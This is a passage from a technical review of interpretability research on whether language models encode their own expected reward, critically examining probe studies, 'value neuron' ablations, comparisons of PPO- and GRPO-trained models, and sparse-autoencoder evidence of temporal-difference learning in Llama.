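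The probes also predicted a model's failures better than ratings based on human students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty. But they trained the probes on each model's own successes and failures, so even a probe that read only the text could have learned which topics that model tends to fail on. A useful test would be to train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict another model's success. If it did equally well, the hidden states would seem to describe the problem rather than the model's own chance of solving it.

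When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the probe's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The drop may have little to do with the model's representations, because the correlation for word-frequency predictions also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, leaving the probe's lead almost unchanged. When a model solves nearly every question, its success rate varies less between questions, and with only five answers per question, much of the remaining variation is chance.

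Such probes may also fail on new kinds of problem. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. The probes generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning. Their scores were also closely related to whether a model replied "I don't know", which suggests that they had found something like confidence.

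### Before and after reinforcement learning

The OLMo-3-7B checkpoint used in the POISE experiments came from just before the reinforcement learning stage of its original training and had learned from preference comparisons. Two smaller models in the experiments had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues do not give the training history of Qwen3-4B or GPT-OSS-120B.

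On the two imitation-trained models, the probe's correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.84. Expected reward can therefore be decoded from a model that was not trained with reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had shaped the text these models imitated.

The OLMo-3-7B run comes closest to tracking expected reward starting before reinforcement learning. The probe's average error rose early in training and then stayed around 0.34 to 0.36. These errors are hard to interpret because the probe's target was the reward of one other answer. For a prompt the model solves half the time, even a perfect estimate of 0.5 would be off by 0.5 every time.

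In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes for a related quantity, problem difficulty, to 60 models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.824 with human difficulty ratings before they trained the model with GRPO. They fitted new probes at every training step, as the model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human-rated difficulty performed about as well as before or better, but probes for difficulty based on other language models' performance got worse, by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

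Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that GRPO strengthens the signal for the human rating and overwrites the one for the rating based on other models' results, which they consider noisy. But neither rating measures the trained model's own expected reward. As that model improves, its success rate may diverge from the other models', so a probe for its own success could improve while the probe for theirs gets worse.

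Supervised training may do more than reinforcement learning to make information decodable from a model's hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to test how well OLMo-2-7B kept track of information in its context. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that the correctness of an answer was easier to decode from a model trained to imitate long reasoning than from an ordinary chat model of the same size, and tentatively attributes the difference to the supervised training.

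Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance. The differences were within the margin of error. The earliest checkpoint was at step 200, so they could have missed an earlier change.

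Some of the components that models use to check answers also predate reinforcement learning. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game from the previous section. Disabling certain attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers, and the base model already had similar components. Recognising that an answer has reached the target is easier than predicting whether it will, but it could help a model make that prediction.

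Information can also remain decodable while the way a model represents it changes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted probes before and after GRPO to separate reasoning from memorization. The average cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions was 0.44, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Refitting alone could explain some of this difference, which one could check by fitting two probes to different data from the same model. Still, a reward probe that works before training may fail afterwards only because nobody refitted it.

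### From the value of a prompt to the value of a step

POISE estimates V(x), the expected reward for a prompt before the model starts writing. The value of a partial answer, V(x, y₁…yₜ), also depends on the tokens written so far. For example, a model might solve a problem half the time, but its chance of success could rise to 0.8 after a good first step or fall to 0.1 after an arithmetic mistake. The correct output for the POISE probe is 0.5 in every case, even when its input includes the mistake. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether hidden states track changes in expected reward as the model writes.

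Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came closer to testing this by predicting whether a particular answer would be correct. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step scored 0.787, while a classifier using that step's text scored 0.590. They take the gap as evidence that the model detects errors the text does not show. But problem difficulty could explain part of the gap, because the hidden state also carries information about the question, and the text classifier was not given the question.

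To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers to the same problem. In three of four models, the probe rated the wrong answers as clearly more likely to be wrong, which difficulty can't explain. In the fourth there was almost no difference. These comparisons used complete answers and only 13 to 24 problems per model. They also tested what they call an RL-trained reasoning model, but it was one of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For that model, the probe rated the correct answers as slightly more likely to be wrong, but the difference was not significant.

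*Privy to the Foil* includes a test for critics that would also suit a probe for the value of a step. The test takes partial answers to the same prompt, estimates the value of each from many completions, and checks whether the critic gives the best one the highest value. Because the partial answers share a prompt, knowing the prompt's difficulty doesn't help the critic rank them.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by altering the hidden states. Subtracting the probe's error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Blending the hidden states equally with those from a correct answer reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal.

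The blending result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an intervention that makes the output incoherent has probably damaged much more than a value estimate. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A low estimate could lead a model to check its work or try another method without finding the right answer. Raising the estimate might then stop the checking, which would show that the model uses the estimate even if accuracy stayed the same.

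Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a probe direction towards "easy", which improved its accuracy, shortened its answers and made it write more code. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model solved the problem. The direction may therefore affect the style of the answer more than any estimate of success, and steering in random directions would help distinguish these effects. A more targeted approach is to remove individual neurons that predict reward.

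## Neurons in language models that track expected reward

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) took this approach in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They found that fewer than 1% of the coordinates in a layer's hidden state, the vector passed from layer to layer, are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem, and that setting those coordinates to zero badly damages its reasoning. They call these coordinates value neurons, after neurons in the brain that represent how much something is worth. The hidden state of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model has 3,584 coordinates, so 1% is about 36.

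### Finding the value neurons

A model answers each problem once and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A probe with one hidden layer turns the hidden state at each token into a predicted reward, V. Xu and colleagues train the probe in the way one would train a critic, by reducing the squares of these errors:

- δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) for every step before the last
- δₜ = r − V(sₜ) for the last step

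where r is the reward and γ is 0.99999. Each prediction therefore learns from the next one, and only the final prediction learns directly from the reward.

To find the coordinates that matter most, the researchers added up the absolute weights connecting each coordinate to the probe's hidden layer. They deleted the coordinates with the lowest totals, without retraining the probe, and tested how well it could still separate problems the model would solve from problems it would fail. The probe's score stayed roughly level, and sometimes rose, even when they deleted 99% of the coordinates. They saw the same pattern on maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, and in Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

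The occasional rise is understandable because many of the probe's weights probably fit noise. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the probe's first layer has about 3.7 million weights, and on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the probe learned from answers to only 400 of them. The pruning shows only that the selected coordinates are sufficient. The discarded 99% could hold the same information, and training a new probe on them would test this.

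Xu and colleagues mostly tested the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. As with POISE, the prediction may therefore mainly reflect how hard the prompt is. They compared value neurons from layers 2–4 with other predictors of success, using four models and two benchmarks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

| Predictor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
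| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's first token | 0.48 |

For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neurons also had the advantage of being scored at the best of 15 pruning levels. With about 100 test problems from MATH500, a single score has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The value neurons may well encode more than question length, but these figures don't rule out simple features of the text as the explanation for their scores.

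### Changes in expected reward between steps

Xu and colleagues train a second probe to predict how expected reward changes from one paragraph of reasoning to the next, which is harder to explain by the prompt alone. They estimate these changes by sampling, and the probe predicts them from the average activations in the paragraph. They call the coordinates the probe relies on "dopamine neurons" because dopamine neurons in the brain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

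The second probe also kept its accuracy under heavy pruning, but its accuracy was modest. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across layers when only changes larger than 0.3 were included, and 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1.

Filtering for large changes partly brings back the problem of difficulty. A change larger than 0.3 must be a fall if the chance of success starts at 0.9, and a rise if it starts at 0.1. A probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones could therefore often predict the direction of the change. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by normalizing each neuron's activations within a response, which removes any signal that stays constant throughout.

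In their examples, the activation of neuron 1517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. These examples are weak evidence because they selected the neuron for behaving this way on MATH500. However, it was also among the 50 neurons they selected in that layer using a different set of maths problems.

The probe is accurate enough to improve a model's answers. In one experiment, three models each wrote four candidates for every paragraph, and a program kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model to judge them.

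Another method scored each paragraph by its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. For a policy at the soft optimum, this difference would be proportional to the advantage. The method reached only 63.5%, so the activations provided useful information that this score missed. But the probe scores a paragraph only after the model has written it, and an outside program chooses among the paragraphs, so the probe's gain doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

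### Removing the neurons

To test whether a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set these neurons, 1% of the coordinates in a single layer, to zero while the model solved MATH500 problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% for layer 2, 13.6% for layer 3, 29.4% for layer 4 and 1.2% for layer 5, an average of 20.3%. When they zeroed random coordinates in the same layers instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%.

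Random coordinates are an easy control to beat, because most coordinates may matter little. Xu and colleagues therefore also removed four kinds of component that other researchers had singled out as unusual:

- Massive activations are a few values far larger than the rest.
- Super weights are single weights with an outsized effect on the model.
- Rogue dimensions are coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states.
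- Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content.

The accuracies for layer 2, in per cent, were:

| Removed | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Massive activations | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| Super weights | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Attention sinks | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
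| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

Xu and colleagues identified the neurons using a probe trained on maths, but removing them also hurt performance on science questions. They also ran a comparison with factual recall, and concluded from their interventions that value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals.

Factual recall is a limited control because it usually needs only a short answer. If the damage gave every token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a three-token answer would come out intact 98.5% of the time, but a 300-token solution only 22% of the time. Removing neurons that have nothing to do with reward could therefore harm reasoning much more than recall. A better control would be a long task that doesn't depend on judging the chance of success, such as copying or translating a long text.

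Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of the model's answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may have large activations. Setting a value of 30 to zero is a much bigger change than setting a value of 1 to zero, and it also affects the other coordinates, because Qwen models divide the hidden state by its root mean square before each computation. If one coordinate is 30 and 99 others are 1, the root mean square is about 3.2. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces it to about 1, which makes the others about three times as large after the division.

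The massive-activations control suggests that the few most extreme values are not responsible for the effect of zeroing value neurons, but these neurons could still have larger activations than randomly chosen ones. Comparing them with random neurons of similar average activation size would test whether size explains the effect. Another test would be to replace each value neuron's activation with its average over many problems instead of with zero, which removes information about the current problem but keeps the activation at its usual size.

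### Why the damage does not show that the model uses value

Even with these controls, a drop in accuracy would be ambiguous. Because V(s) cancels in the softmax, a model can solve problems without using it, and removing an unused estimate should not lower accuracy. If the model did use the estimate, for example to decide when to check its work, losing it should mainly affect problems where checking matters. An accuracy of 1.2% means the model also failed on nearly all the easy problems, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a value estimate.

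The neurons could instead represent something the model needs to interpret the problem. For example, a neuron that distinguishes algebra from geometry would help predict success if the model is better at algebra. Removing it could also ruin the solution, because the model would lose information about the type of problem. The probe and the removal experiment would then both give the observed results even if the model never estimated its chance of success.

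Xu and colleagues also report that removing the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of neuron 1517, while removing a random 20% barely shifted them. They interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But if removing the value neurons stops the model from following the problem, many later neurons will probably change, whatever they represent.

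*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that deleting the single direction a probe reads often leaves the same information elsewhere in the activations, where a new probe can find it. The paper recommends training a new probe after the deletion, before interpreting any drop in performance. If a new probe could still predict the original model's success from the remaining 99% of coordinates, lost value information would be a less convincing explanation for the fall in accuracy.

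Results from removing neurons have also been fragile in other comparisons between brains and language models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested several of these comparisons in 17 models. Linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of cities in every model, but whether removing the neurons for one language left another intact depended on how the researchers selected the neurons and which text they sampled.

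### Comparing a PPO model with a critic-free one

Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of two models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero and Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo. The first was trained with PPO, which uses a critic. The second, like all the models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), was trained with GRPO, which does not. If value neurons came from training with a critic, only the PPO model should have them.

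Xu and colleagues write that both models come from Qwen-2.5-7B. However, RLHFlow, the group that released the PPO model, gives that model's starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B in its model card *Online-DPO-R1*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is descended from Qwen2.5, but its developers continued pre-training on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). The two models therefore share an ancestor but differ in more than the use of a critic.

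Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and for Qwen-2.5-7B itself, which they treat as the base of both. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. With the top 1% of neurons, averaged over layers 2–4, the results were:

| Models compared | Overlap | Shared neurons out of 36 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.005 | 0.4 |
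| Qwen-2.5-7B and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and PPO-Zero | 0.290 | 16 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 | 14 |

The overlap is far above chance, but shared pre-training could explain it. Both models inherited the same coordinates, and every layer reads from and writes to them, so moving information to different coordinates would require changes throughout the network. GRPO typically changes the weights much less than that, as Hoy and colleagues found with another Qwen model. If two models are trained from different random weights, coordinate 100 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 100 in the other, so they could encode value equally well and still overlap only by chance.

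Comparison with the base model makes this explanation more likely, because each trained model's value neurons overlap more with the base model's than with the other trained model's. If reinforcement learning had created a common set of value neurons, the two trained models should overlap more with each other. Xu and colleagues also take the result as evidence that value-related representations exist before reinforcement learning.

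These results are consistent with a small core of neurons that the probes reliably select. SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero each kept 16 of the base model's 36 neurons and shared 14 of them, whereas random selection would give an overlap of about seven. Neurons with large activations could form such a core. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that two smaller models again produced extreme values in fixed coordinates even when a modified design discouraged this. This core may also explain why Xu and colleagues found similar value neurons with different datasets. In one layer, the top 1% of neurons from school maths and from science questions had an overlap of more than 0.6.

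The comparison also lacks an upper limit. PPO-Zero overlaps with Qwen-2.5-7B as much as SimpleRL-Zoo does, despite a trillion extra tokens of pre-training. Two probes trained on different answers from the same model might also overlap by only about 0.3, in which case the method couldn't detect any effect of training, with or without a critic.

Overlap shows where the selected neurons are, not how accurately they predict return, so it is the wrong measure of what a critic adds. Measuring that would require comparing the probes' accuracy before and after each kind of training, starting from the same model. In PPO for language models, the critic is also usually a separate network, so its value loss may never have reached the policy's layers.

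Mistral-Small-24B might be a better model for this test than Qwen. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B already reasoned well before reinforcement learning and that training barely changed how often it checked its work or backtracked. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers showing these behaviours rose from almost 0% to about 50%. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to estimate its chance of success, the effect should be easier to see in Mistral.

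### Value-like features without reward training

Value-like features can also appear in a model that got no reward during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. They put the history of a task, including any rewards, into the prompt, and the model had to learn from it with its weights fixed.

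In the first task, Llama goes left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earns nothing, and then goes left or right again to earn points. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the first seven. Llama often learned the best sequence. A Q-learning model, which learns action values from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, described Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards or one that repeated past actions.

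The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Some features correlated with the Q-learning model's action values and others with its prediction errors:

δ = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′,a) − Q(s,a)

where s′ is the next state. If the model expected 6 points at the end of an episode and got 9, the error is +3. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with these errors, so it accounts for about a third of their variance. It jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or the effects of the actions.

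Like the standard test for action-value neurons, this method can produce false positives. Demircan and colleagues searched about 16,000 features in each of 80 layers, so some could match fairly well by chance. They also didn't compare Q-learning with a policy-gradient learner, which might produce similar choices without storing action values.

Their interventions add some support. Setting the layer 34 feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make it less like a Q-learner, but that feature may have been inactive most of the time. Setting the layer 34 feature to a strongly negative value weakened the correlations with action values and prediction errors in later layers. Llama therefore seems to use the layer 34 feature, but the feature could represent the latest reward or how surprising that reward was, either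 of which would help the model learn.

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. It predicted them better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 with the prediction errors made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while removing four uncorrelated features had little effect. But these features tracked another agent's expected return, not Llama's own. A probe for return in a language model could likewise detect how well a person or character in the text is doing.

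The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 named points, arranged in three groups, and predicted the next point. Its features correlated with the successor representation, which measures how often each state is expected to come up in the future, with later visits discounted. The highest correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a table of single-step probabilities. Removing one related feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3%, near the maximum possible 25%, to 18.9%.

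The third task suggests how text prediction could make return decodable. Write M(s,s′) for the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s. If reward depends only on the state, then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) × R(s′)

where the sum is over all states s′ and R(s′) is the reward there. Suppose the model expects two discounted visits to a state worth 1 and half a visit to a state worth 4. The value is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. A linear probe only has to learn the rewards to read value from such a representation, even if the network never encountered a reward.

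Pre-training can therefore produce features that track expected return, so finding them in a GRPO-trained model doesn't show that GRPO produced them. But Llama could infer values from rewards in its prompt, whereas the maths problems that Xu and colleagues used contain no rewards. To predict its success on those problems, a model needs information in its weights about which ones it tends to solve. Pre-training may provide some of that information, such as which problems are hard. But a model's success rate changes during reinforcement learning, and the overlap between value neurons doesn't show whether the model's internal estimate changes with it.
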